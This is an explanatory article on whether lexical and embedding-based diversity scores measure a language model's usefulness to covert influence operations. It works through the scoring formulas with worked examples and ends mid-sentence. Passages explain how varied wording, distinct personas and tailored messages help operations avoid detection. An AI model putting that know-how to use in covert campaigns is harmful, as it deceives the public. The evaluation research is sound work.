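# Measuring a language model's capacity to write varied persuasive messages for influence operations

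## Influence operations and the uses of varied wording

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, politicians and firms that sell the service all run them. Much of the work is writing posts, comments, replies and whole articles that appear to come from unrelated people. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write this material quickly and restate one message in hundreds of ways. Some researchers treat this ability as a sign of how much a model would help a covert campaign. Lexical diversity scores quantify it by measuring how varied the words are in a text or a set of texts, but it is far from clear that a higher score means a model would help a campaign more.

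### Who does what in an operation

The operator of an influence operation (the person or group running it) invents personas, which are fictitious identities that accounts post under. Each persona has a name, a biography and ideally its own way of talking. Accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists, and sent direct messages to members of both communities. Other accounts in a network may write little but like, repost and reply to make a persona's posts look popular. Platforms call it coordinated inauthentic behaviour when accounts work together like this while misleading others about who they are.

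The audience is everyone outside the operation whom the operator hopes to reach. When these people view, reply to or share a post, their engagement is authentic. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (OpenAI, 2024) distinguishes this from the engagement that operators fake by replying to their own posts.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) defines an influence operation as any covert or deceptive effort to influence a target audience's opinions, whether the message is true or false. An accurate story therefore qualifies if an invented local resident posts it. Some operators want to rouse people who already agree rather than persuade anyone new. Others only want to crowd an awkward subject out of view, and the quality of any single post then matters much less.

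Copied text has exposed influence operations. The Inside Syria Media Center was a news website run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and some of its journalists were invented. These fake journalists submitted articles to real publications and then began to plagiarise each other, which linked identities that the operator needed to keep separate. An editor who had received one of the articles asked about the resemblance, got an odd reply and started investigating the site.

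### The forecast of 2023

The same 2023 paper gives the fullest early account of the worry that language models would remove this weakness. The paper, a joint project of OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes two relevant arguments, one about cost and one about detection.

The cost argument is simple arithmetic. A writer who earns $w$ an hour and produces $L_h$ posts an hour costs the operator $w/L_h$ per post. With a model, somebody still has to read the output and throw away what will not do. Suppose each output costs $c$ to generate, a reviewer gets through $L_r$ outputs an hour, and a fraction $p$ of them are usable. Each usable post then costs $(c + w/L_r)/p$. When $c$ is close to zero, as it is for an operator who uses a publicly available model, the model wins if

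$$\frac{L_r}{L_h} > \frac{1}{p}.$$

If one output in five is usable, the model saves time only if a reviewer can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. Goldstein and colleagues considered this a very moderate assumption, and their judgment seems right.

Variety does not appear in the formula, but it can affect $p$. An operator who needs posts to look unrelated has little use for a near-duplicate, a text that repeats another with small changes. If half of the otherwise usable outputs were near-duplicates, $p$ would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and the reviewer would have to read more than ten posts in the time it takes to write one. Reducing repetition would avoid this extra reading, but once a model rarely repeats itself, more variety does not raise $p$.

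In 2014–2016, political operatives used automated accounts, or bots, to make topics trend. Writing for a large network was hard work, so the accounts posted identical or nearly identical text, known as "copypasta", which investigators often used to find the networks. Because a language model writes something new each time, Goldstein and colleagues expected it to hide the repetition that bot detection relied on and let small groups look much larger than they are. They also expected detection systems to use other signals in response.

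Two details weaken the argument as a reason to score wording. According to the paper, some well-resourced state operators had already moved from copypasta to carefully developed personas, so they had less copied text to remove. The paper is also imprecise about which kind of variety matters. Its summary table predicts "linguistically distinct" messages, while the discussion describes content that is "semantically distinct" and still serves one narrative. A model could write messages that differ in wording but not in meaning.

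All this was a forecast. Its writers based it on a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021, when GPT-3 was a leading model, and called the task "inherently speculative". They were highly confident only that language models would be useful for influence operations, and left open how. Renée DiResta, one of the paper's co-authors, returned to the subject more than three years after it was published, in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026). She treats the gains in quantity and quality as real and the effect on public opinion as still in question.

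### Three jobs for variety

Lexical diversity is variety in words and word sequences. Semantic diversity is how much the texts in a set differ in what they say, and stylistic diversity is how much they differ in voice and manner, regardless of what they say. Variety within a text is also distinct from variety between texts. A post of forty different words has high within-text diversity, but if it is identical to five hundred other posts, the between-text diversity among them is zero.

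An operator might want variety to avoid duplicate matching, the automatic search for repeated text. Between-text lexical diversity is enough for this. For example, "The bridge toll will ruin small shops" and "Local stores won't survive the new charge for crossing the river" make the same claim but share almost no words, so a system that looks for shared wording would miss the connection, though one that compares meanings might not. Once two posts differ enough to avoid a match, making them differ more has no further benefit for this purpose.

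Making one operator look like many independent people takes much more, because real opponents of a toll, for example, have different reasons for opposing it. They also wander off the subject, get different facts wrong and punctuate differently. Posts that imitate them need both semantic and stylistic diversity, and the style must vary between personas but stay consistent within each one. A score computed over the pooled posts cannot distinguish consistent personas from random variation. Small writing habits can also survive any amount of rewording. Investigators have identified inauthentic accounts by a misused idiom, a recurring grammatical error, or a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe.

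Lexical scores capture little of a writer's voice. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), a study of simulated social media users, compares model-written political tweets with real ones by type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The aim is to match the human ratio rather than exceed it. Among the real users, Democrats and Republicans had similar lexical diversity, and politically neutral users had more. The score therefore could not show whether a persona sounded like a Democrat or a Republican.

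*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) argues that each message from a coordinated set of AI agents can look organic, with the coordination visible only in the overall distribution of opinion. Adding 80 agents who took the opposing side raised the proportion against by 12.5% on abortion and 33.2% on capitalism. These discussions were simulated, but they illustrate why an operator might care more about the number of apparent speakers than about the wording of any one post.

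An operation can also vary a message to suit different audiences. It might tell shopkeepers that the toll will reduce their trade, and commuters that it will cost them a week's wages a year. This mainly requires semantic diversity, with some stylistic diversity so that each version suits its readers, and the differences must match the audiences. Measures of variety don't detect that match, since a thousand versions would score just as well if they were handed out at random. Goldstein and colleagues pointed out that a model could write an original article for every combination of readers' demographic traits, which no staff of human writers could manage. They were unsure this would be worthwhile, because that depends on how much more persuasive a tailored article is than one or a few good general ones.

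### From a score to an operator's gain

Anyone judging a model's danger should consider uplift, which is what an operator achieves with the model beyond what they would achieve without it. Measuring uplift requires comparing results with and without the model, as in a trial on biological weapons run by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Outside graders scored the plans against a rubric, and the difference between the groups' scores is the estimate of uplift.

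A diversity score measures the variety in a set of texts, but not how much a model adds to what an operator could already produce. An operator with twenty competent writers may already have all the variety the campaign can use, in which case a model with an excellent score would perhaps add speed but no useful variety. An operator working alone in a foreign language might gain a great deal from the same model.

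Whether the score can stand in for uplift anyway is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the thing its users take it to measure. For a lexical diversity score, the inference runs along a chain:

generated texts → score → detection by platforms → effect on readers → gain to the operator

A score for varied wording is informative about the danger of influence operations only if four conditions hold. The score has to reflect the kind of variety that an operation needs. That variety has to make posts harder to detect, even though platforms can also look at how accounts behave. The posts that survive have to reach real people and affect them. Finally, the operation has to achieve more than the operator could have achieved without the model. If any of these conditions fails, the score may still describe the texts accurately, but it doesn't measure the danger.

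### Who has used diversity scores as a sign of this capability

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), a Stanford benchmark of 30 models, includes tests for disinformation. In one test, called narrative reiteration, a model received a thesis about COVID-19 or climate change and had to write headlines supporting it. Paid raters judged whether the headlines from six models supported the thesis and looked like real news. The researchers also measured the variety of the outputs automatically. They reasoned that a model is useful for disinformation only if its outputs differ, because overlapping texts are easier to detect. As a "proxy for diversity" they used self-BLEU, which measures how much the texts in a set share word sequences (lower means more varied), and entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its choices of the next word.

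No one tested the texts on a detector, so the link between the score and detection was an assumption. The check did separate models that produced the same output every time, such as Google's T5, from models that did not, and it seems reasonable for that purpose. It is much less convincing as a ranking. Raters gave text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, the highest average for supporting the thesis, 4.22 out of 5, while the older davinci got 3.60. Yet Liang and colleagues report that OpenAI's instruction-trained series was much less varied than its original GPT-3 models, so diversity alone would have favoured the weaker writer. GLM, a model from Tsinghua University that also had low overlap, scored 1.27 out of 5 for looking like a real headline.

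In another test, Liang and colleagues asked six models to write divisive social media posts aimed at particular groups. The models' average scores for addressing the intended audience ranged from −0.06 to 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers concluded that the models could promote an argument with diverse text but still struggled to target it. However, Buchanan and colleagues found in 2021 that models could adapt their language to specific groups, according to the summary in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024). These models are old and weak by present standards, and newer ones may well target better. Self-BLEU scores would not show any such improvement, because they measure only how much the texts overlap with one another.

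Researchers have also used these statistics for other purposes. *DISCO* (2022), a paper on generating training examples for language models, reports self-BLEU but warns that it captures "lexical and syntactic diversity only", and adds a separate measure of the diversity of information. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) lists lexical diversity among the features that distinguish model-written messages from human ones, but attributes part of the models' persuasive advantage to a confident style. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of coordinated activity on Telegram, mentions an earlier score by the same researchers that combined lexical diversity with the timing of posts, repeated rhetoric and similarity of meaning. The score was for detecting coordination and did not measure any model's abilities.

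Researchers can study disinformation capability without diversity scores. *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) relies mainly on assessing the arguments in the generated texts, and states that it does not measure how convincing they are.

No AI developer appears to have published an evaluation of this capability based on a lexical diversity score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a test of how much the model could help a malicious operator, in which the model runs a simulated campaign and is scored out of 32 on how well it does so. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its threshold for harmful manipulation as covering models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviours. A company representative said its evaluations include human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights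 risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

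## How lexical diversity is calculated

Self-BLEU, the Stanford benchmark's proxy for diversity, is one of several common formulas, all of which measure repetition. They differ in whether they count single words or longer sequences, and in whether they count repeats within one text or across a set.

Two invented sets of posts about a bus line make the differences easier to see.

Set A:

- The new bus line wastes public money
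- That extra coach route squanders taxpayers' cash
- Another transit link burns up council funds

Set B:

- The new bus line wastes public money
- The new bus line skips the hospital
- The new bus line replaces local drivers

Each set has 21 words. Set A contains one argument, stated three times. Set B contains three arguments, about cost, hospital access and jobs, in sentences that all begin the same way.

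### Scores for a single text

The simplest measure is the type-token ratio (TTR). For a text with $N$ words, or tokens, and $V$ different words, or types, the formula is

$$\mathrm{TTR} = \frac{V}{N}.$$

"The new bus line skips the hospital" contains "the" twice, so it has six types, seven tokens and a ratio of 0.86. The other five sentences repeat no words and score 1.00. The averages, 1.00 for Set A and 0.95 for Set B, are nearly equal because each score covers one sentence and does not measure its similarity to the others.

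A wider vocabulary raises the ratio, and repeating words lowers it. The ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because common words such as "the" and "of" keep recurring. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-written Hindi, still uses the ratio, with a warning that it is sensitive to length.

The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) limits the problem by considering only a fixed number of words at once. A window of $W$ words, often 50, moves through the text one word at a time, and the score is the average ratio over all the windows:

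$$\mathrm{MATTR} = \frac{1}{N-W+1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-W+1}\frac{V_i}{W},$$

where $V_i$ is the number of types in the window that starts at word $i$. Repeating a word soon after its last use lowers the score, but repeating it 200 words later does not. The window also has to fit inside the text, which is awkward for social media, where a 280-character post rarely reaches 50 words.

The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) fixes the ratio and counts the words instead. McCarthy and Jarvis (2010), in *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D*, define it as the average length of the word strings that maintain a set level of variation. A program reads through the text and updates the type-token ratio after each word. When the ratio drops below a threshold, usually 0.72, the program closes that span and starts a fresh count. For $m$ spans of lengths $n_1, \dots, n_m$, *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written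 texts* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{MTLD} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j.$$

A writer who repeats few words produces longer spans, so a higher score means more variety. None of the bus-line sentences would close even one span, and software needs a convention for texts that short.

### Scores for a set of texts

Distinct-n extends the type-token ratio to a whole set. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and

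$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{different } n\text{-grams in the set}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams in the set}}.$$

Distinct-1 is the type-token ratio of the pooled posts. Set A never repeats a word, so it scores 21/21, or 1.00. Set B repeats "the new bus line", so it has only 12 different words and scores 12/21, or 0.57. For distinct-2, each seven-word sentence contains six pairs of neighbouring words, which makes 18 per set. All 18 pairs are different in Set A, which scores 1.00, and 12 are different in Set B, which scores 0.67.

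In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) used distinct-1 and distinct-2 to check whether chatbots had stopped giving stock replies such as "I don't know". They divided both counts by the total number of words. Calculated that way, Set A's distinct-2 would be 18/21, or 0.86, even though the set repeats no word pairs, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

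Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score from machine translation that compares a candidate text with one or more reference texts. For each $n$, usually from 1 to 4, $p_n$ is the proportion of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. BLEU is the geometric mean of these proportions, multiplied by a penalty $b$ that falls below 1 if the candidate is too short:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = b\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

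*Towards More Effective Table-to-Text Generation* (2024) explains that BLEU also clips its counts, so a candidate gets no extra credit for repeating a matching word. In *Texygen*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) turned BLEU into a measure of variety by scoring each generated text with all the others as its references, then averaging the scores.

In Set B, each sentence shares four of its seven words with the others, three of its six pairs, two of its five triples and one of its four runs of four. (Clipping excludes the second "the" in the hospital sentence.) The set therefore scores

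$$\left(\tfrac{4}{7}\cdot\tfrac{3}{6}\cdot\tfrac{2}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.41,$$

while Set A scores 0. Stopping at pairs would give Set B 0.53. The choice can matter much more than that: one of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested scored 0.92 with sequences of up to two words and 0.41 with sequences of up to five. Self-BLEU also tends to rise as a set grows, because each text then has more references to match.

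The compression ratio relies on ordinary file compression. The program gzip shortens a file by replacing a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive files shrink more. Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, join all the texts into one file and calculate

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\text{original size}}{\text{compressed size}}.$$

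Here a higher compression ratio means more repetition. Other researchers read the ratio the opposite way, as in *SPA* (2026), a paper on adding knowledge to language models, so the direction needs checking each time. Compression is quick, while Shaib and colleagues estimated that scores comparing texts pair by pair would take 48 to 800 hours for about 50,000 texts. However, gzip searches back only 32 kilobytes, or between five and six thousand English words, so the ratio does not reflect the repetition if two identical posts are further apart than that in the file.

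| Score | Variety measured | More variety gives | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTR, averaged over posts | Within-text | Higher score | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| MATTR | Within-text | Higher score | Too short | Too short |
| MTLD | Within-text | Higher score | Too short | Too short |
| Distinct-1 | Between-text, with some within-text | Higher score | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Distinct-2 | Between-text, with some within-text | Higher score | 1.00 | 0.67 |
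| Self-BLEU, up to four words | Between-text | Lower score | 0 | 0.41 |
| Compression ratio | Between-text, with some within-text | Lower score | Too short | Too short |

Set A scores as more diverse than Set B on every set-level measure that works at this size, although its messages all make the same point. An operator who wanted to imitate three independent opponents of the bus line might well prefer Set B for its different reasons, even if its shared opening made duplicates easier to match. Measures based on embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers, are meant to capture the differences in meaning that these formulas miss.

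### Why length distorts the scores

Vocabulary grows more slowly than text. Heaps' law describes the pattern as $V \approx K N^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Dividing by $N$ gives

$$\mathrm{TTR} \approx K N^{\beta-1},$$

which falls as the text gets longer. If $\beta$ is 0.7, doubling the length multiplies the ratio by about 0.81, even though the writer's habits are the same. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, point out that psychologists ran into this problem decades ago with children's speech. The more a child said, the lower the child's score.

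Shaib and colleagues scored news articles averaging 452 words, then scored only the first three sentences of each, which averaged 76 words in total. The compression ratio fell from 2.62 to 2.37, so the same journalists' writing looked more varied. MATTR, which should be nearly unaffected by text length, still rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86.

The number of texts in a set also affects its score. In *Beware of Words*, Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write 126 essays, which together contained 52,778 words, 4,551 of them different. The pooled ratio of different words to total words is 0.09, far below what any one essay would score alone. Distinct-1 for 126 essays therefore cannot be compared with distinct-1 for 30.

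Prompt instructions can also affect diversity scores by changing the length of the text. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) reports that scores improved substantially when the prompt set a length limit. The paper attributes this to less repetition, but shorter texts tend to score better on most of these measures anyway.

One remedy is to cut every text to the same length, as *SPA* did at exactly 100 words. This can change a ranking. Shaib and colleagues used compression ratio to compare how repetitive six models were when summarising news articles. StableLM was the most repetitive at first, but Llama-2 was after the researchers cut all the summaries to the length of the shortest. Cutting discards any repetition that comes later in a text, and if a new model wrote shorter outputs, researchers would have to rescore all the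 others.

Liu and colleagues adjust the formula instead. They divide the number of different words by the number that random choice would produce on average. For $C$ words drawn from a vocabulary of $S$ equally likely words, the adjusted score is

$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{V}{S\left[1-\left(\frac{S-1}{S}\right)^{C}\right]}.$$

The denominator grows more slowly than $C$, which reduces the penalty on longer sets. Two chatbots both scored 2.35 on the ordinary distinct score, but after the adjustment the one that wrote longer replies scored 5.23 and the other scored 4.80. On Twitter data, however, the adjusted score still fell as texts got longer, probably because the platform's length limit makes people pack more into fewer words. This is a serious limitation here because short posts make up a large part of what influence operations write.

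### The penalty-adjusted ratio

Deshpande, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Penalty Goes a Long Way*, had seven small open models write 12,000 video scripts each. Changing the number of formatting instructions was enough to move the typical length of one model's scripts between about 200 and 400 words, and the shortest scripts looked the most varied on both TTR and the compression ratio. Their alternative, PATTR, adds a penalty for missing a target length $L_T$:

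$$\mathrm{PATTR} = \frac{V}{N + |N - L_T|}.$$

Suppose the target is 400 words. A 200-word script with 130 different words has a TTR of 0.65 and a PATTR of 130/400, or 0.33. A 400-word script with 200 different words scores 0.50 on both. A 600-word script with 260 different words has a TTR of 0.43 and a PATTR of 260/800, or 0.33.

When a text is shorter than the target, the denominator always equals $L_T$, so PATTR is the number of different words divided by a constant. Longer texts usually contain more different words, so the correction lets the user choose which length to favour rather than removing the effect of length. For the model Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the correlation between PATTR and length was −0.42 with a target of 100 words, 0.03 with a target of 275 and 0.91 with a target of 400.

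Deshpande and colleagues also ranked scripts in groups of ten and recorded how often the top script came from the shortest quarter. A measure unaffected by length would rank one of these first about 25% of the time. For the model OLMo-2-13B, the figure was 67% with the compression ratio, 38% with MATTR, and 0.6% with PATTR at a 400-word target, which is a strong bias against short scripts. With a 200-word target, PATTR's figure was 29% for OLMo but 90% for another model, Phi-3-medium.

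PATTR suits tasks with a natural length, such as a 1,000-word essay. But it scores one text at a time, so it cannot detect copying between posts.

### ChatGPT's essays and people's essays

In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025) compared 120 essays by ChatGPT with 240 by people. All the essays answered the same question from an English test, on whether broad knowledge is better than specialising in one subject. Four versions of ChatGPT wrote 30 essays each. Half of the people were native English speakers and half were not, with equal numbers at four education levels from high school to doctorate.

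The study measured six dimensions of lexical diversity:

| Dimension | What it measures | ChatGPT mean | Human mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Words in the essay | 465.53 | 273.01 |
| Abundance | Different words | 249.32 | 130.97 |
| Variety–repetition | MATTR, 50-word window | 42.99 | 38.49 |
| Evenness | How equally the essay uses its different words | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Disparity | Words that share a meaning | 1.04 | 1.03 |
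| Dispersion | Repeats within 20 words (lower is more varied) | 6.87 | 16.39 |

The MATTR figures appear to be the number of different words per 50-word window, equivalent to ratios of 0.86 and 0.77. All six differences were statistically significant, and Kendro and colleagues interpret them all as greater diversity in ChatGPT's essays. The two newer models were further from the human average than the two older ones. On MATTR, GPT-4.5 averaged 44.18 and o4-mini 44.97, compared with 41.28 for GPT-3.5 and between 38.31 and 38.73 for the eight human groups. A classifier that used only the four dimensions unrelated to length correctly labelled 70 of 72 essays as human- or machine-written, but it could not distinguish native speakers from non-native ones.

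The human essays score well below GPT-3.5's on MATTR but slightly above them on the raw type-token ratio (TTR), because GPT-3.5's essays were much longer. The model's essays averaged 213 different words out of 468, a ratio of about 0.46, while the human essays averaged 131 out of 273, or 0.48.

The results come from one essay question, and some participants may have rushed because they received a flat fee. Some earlier studies found model-written text less varied than human writing, while others found mixed results. If the results carry over to political posts, a higher diversity score could be a disadvantage for an operator whose personas are supposed to sound like ordinary people.

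### Varied within each text, repetitive across the set

A model can score higher than people on lexical diversity within each text and still reuse the same words across texts. For example, ten 50-word posts by a model might each contain 40 different words, all drawn from the same set of 60. Ten posts of the same length by different people might each contain only 35 different words, with 15 shared by all ten posts and 20 found in none of the others.

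The model's posts are more varied individually, with an average TTR of 0.80 against 0.70 for the people's posts. But its ten posts together contain at most 60 different words out of 500, for a distinct-1 of 0.12, while the people's posts contain 215, for a distinct-1 of 0.43. A similar result is plausible in practice because one model writes all its posts from the same learned probabilities and tends to reuse the same words, whereas the ten people have different vocabularies.

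Kendro and colleagues did not measure overlap between essays, so their results cannot show whether ChatGPT repeated itself from one essay to the next. Other work suggests that models do. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), vocabulary grew much faster with additional human text than with additional text from any of the models. The models also scored lower on the study's overall measure of lexical diversity, averaging 79.60 against 89.15 for people, so models may not always have an advantage within each text either.

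Shaib and colleagues found a smaller effect in stories that people wrote alone or with a model's help. The average length was almost the same in each condition, between 370 and 375 words, so differences in length did not distort the scores. The compression ratio was 2.90 for people writing alone, 2.94 with GPT-3 and 3.06 with a later model trained to follow instructions. Self-BLEU also rose, from 0.018 for people writing alone to 0.020 with GPT-3 and 0.022 with the later model. These differences are modest, and a person wrote at least part of every story.

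The two kinds of score can also respond differently to the same change. Martínez and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write as a learned person with a rich vocabulary. This raised the diversity of the essays as a set but made little difference to MATTR and MTLD, which they calculated for each essay separately.

### Random words score highest

None of these formulas measures whether a text makes sense. If a program picked 1,000 words at random from a vocabulary of 30,522, the size Liu and colleagues used in their experiments, about 984 would be distinct. That is a TTR of 0.98, roughly twice that of the human essays in the ChatGPT comparison, which were much shorter. Self-BLEU would be close to zero, because random texts share almost no word sequences. The expectation-adjusted score does not solve this, because it compares a text with random word choice, so random words score about 1 by design.

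When Martínez and colleagues increased the randomness of ChatGPT's word choices, MATTR and MTLD rose sharply, but at the highest settings the essays broke down into fragments and invented words. The researchers excluded those essays after looking at them. An automatic ranking without this check would have put them first. Within the range that produced readable text, randomness made only a small difference to the scores.

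Diversity scores can also mislead when the text is coherent. In the chatbot study by Li and colleagues, an older translation-based system had a distinct-1 of 0.098, nearly double the 0.051 of the team's own best method, yet judges preferred the replies from the team's method. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) found no significant correlation between the expectation-adjusted scores of short stories and readers' ratings of their originality, surprise or value.

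For this reason, researchers rarely use diversity scores alone, according to the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020). A fair comparison of persuasive posts requires at least discarding outputs that are unreadable or fail to make the intended argument, then scoring equal numbers of the remaining posts at similar lengths. The proportion discarded should be reported with the score, because discarded posts add to the operator's costs.

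## Whether diversity scores capture differences in meaning and voice

Researchers use embeddings to compare texts by meaning rather than by shared words. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a model assigns to a text. Developers train the model to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, so the distance between two embeddings represents a difference in meaning. They can also train an embedding model on style, so that the distance represents a difference in voice.

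### Distances and the Vendi score

The similarity of two embeddings is usually the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. Mean pairwise distance is the average of one minus this similarity over every pair in a set of $n$ texts:

$$\mathrm{MPD} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(x_i,x_j)\bigr).$$

This average becomes less informative as variety grows. If a large set of posts makes $m$ unrelated arguments equally often, and all posts making the same argument are identical, the mean distance is about $1-1/m$. That is 0.50 for two arguments, 0.75 for four and 0.88 for eight. Doubling the number of arguments from four to eight therefore raises the score by only a sixth.

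Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure without this weakness. They borrowed it from ecology, where biologists describe a habitat by its effective number of species. The calculation starts from a table $K$ that holds the similarity of every text to every other, with 1s on the diagonal. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$ are numbers that add up to 1 and show how the set's variation divides among independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

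$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

If all the texts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If none of the $n$ texts resembles any other, every eigenvalue is $1/n$ and the score is $n$. A Vendi score of 8 therefore means the set is as varied as eight completely dissimilar texts, however many texts it contains. In the example above, the score would be exactly $m$.

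Real texts fall between these extremes. If every pair among three posts has a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are about 0.93, 0.03 and 0.03, and the Vendi score is 1.3. If the similarity is 0.3, the eigenvalues are about 0.53, 0.23 and 0.23, and the score is 2.8. With a good embedding model, three rewordings of one complaint should score closer to 1.3 and three separate complaints closer to 2.8, even when lexical scores rank them the other way round.

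*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the Vendi score with a setting called the order, which controls how much rare items count. Suppose 95 of 100 posts make the same argument in the same way, and the other five each make an unrelated one. The score is 2.2 at order 0.5, 1.3 at order 1 (the standard version) and 1.05 at infinite order, where only the dominant argument matters. Two researchers using different orders could therefore correctly report quite different scores for the same posts.

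Scores also depend on the choice of measure. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), by Su, Wegmann and colleagues, tested whether 21 embedding measures could correctly rank sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences by diversity. The researchers controlled how many topics each set covered, how evenly it covered them, and how widely the topics were spread. Graph entropy, which summarises the distances around each text, had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true order, and the Vendi score had 0.77. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than both, and its results changed considerably with the embedding model. The researchers advise against using it. Telling Wikipedia topics apart is probably easier than telling apart an operator's posts, which may all be about one toll.

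### Counting only usable differences

Embedding scores, like lexical ones, can reward rubbish. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore define effective semantic diversity, which gives no credit for outputs that fail a quality check:

$$\text{effective semantic diversity} = \frac{\text{different meanings among the valid outputs}}{\text{all outputs}}.$$

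Suppose one model writes 100 posts, of which 40 are usable and make 30 different arguments. It scores 0.30. Another model also writes 100 posts, of which 90 are usable and make 45 different arguments. It scores 0.45, although a larger proportion of its usable posts repeat each other. An operator who wanted many arguments would get more from the second model. If a reviewer rejects every post that repeats an earlier argument, the score is close to the fraction of usable outputs in Goldstein and colleagues' cost calculation.

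The definition needs a way to decide whether two outputs mean the same thing. Shypula and colleagues mainly used computer programs, because they could settle the question by running them. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and collected 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran without errors on every test input, and two programs had the same meaning if they produced the same results. Stories have no such test, so for creative writing the researchers used a softer version for each pair of texts $a$ and $b$:

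$$d(a,b) = V(a)\,V(b)\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{Sim}(a,b)\bigr).$$

Here $V$ is a quality rating from 0 to 1 and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is a similarity rating on the same scale. Another language model supplied both ratings, so the result is only as reliable as that model's judgment. The same limitation would apply to scores for persuasive posts.

The proportion also depends on how many outputs a researcher collects. If there are only 12 sensible arguments against a toll, the highest possible score is 0.38 for 32 posts and 0.012 for 1,000. An operator with 1,000 accounts may want the same 12 arguments repeated many times in different voices, but that repetition lowers effective semantic diversity.

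### Testing the scores against people's judgments

The usual test of a diversity score comes from Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. They collected sets of texts whose diversity had been deliberately raised or lowered, then checked whether each score rose or fell accordingly.

In the main test, paid workers wrote five responses to a prompt, making the content as different as possible. Each worker then chose one of them and rephrased it five times. Both sets varied in wording, but only the first varied in content. The researchers collected 200 sets for each of three tasks, and other workers rated how diverse the sets were. The table gives each method's correlation with the intended level of content diversity.

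| Method | Story endings | Replies to comments | Sentence completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Embedding distance (Sentence-BERT) | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| People's ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Embeddings did much better than word counts at detecting differences in content, and people did better still. Part of the embeddings' success came from differences in wording. Every embedding-based score did worse on sets the researchers picked out in which distinct-n had no relation to content. For replies, the best correlation was 0.6, compared with 0.7 for people.

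Another test varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Distinct-n scores had correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 with temperature, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for human ratings. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes a text's form rather than its meaning. A researcher who tested a lexical score only by raising the temperature would therefore find that it worked very well, but learn little about whether it measured variety of content.

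Human ratings are an imperfect standard, however. In pilot experiments, people gave badly written sets of responses low diversity ratings even when the responses varied. They also struggled to judge more than ten responses at once, so asking someone to read 500 posts from an operation and rate their diversity would not work.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, used a language model as the judge instead. In the main task, three models wrote sets of four plausible sentences containing given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". The researchers made some sets less varied by substituting paraphrases, and made others worse by shuffling words or asking for absurd sentences. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every set from 1 to 5, and they counted how often each of 12 scores agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets was more diverse,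 with about half being the rate expected from guessing.

On 70 pairs of well-written sets, GPT-4o's judgments matched those of five linguistically trained people 80.6% of the time on average. The people agreed only moderately with each other.

Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o on 48% to 53% of pairs, depending on which model had written the sentences, so it was no better than guessing. The Vendi score with embeddings agreed on 73% to 81%. Splitting the results by quality shows where the lexical scores failed:

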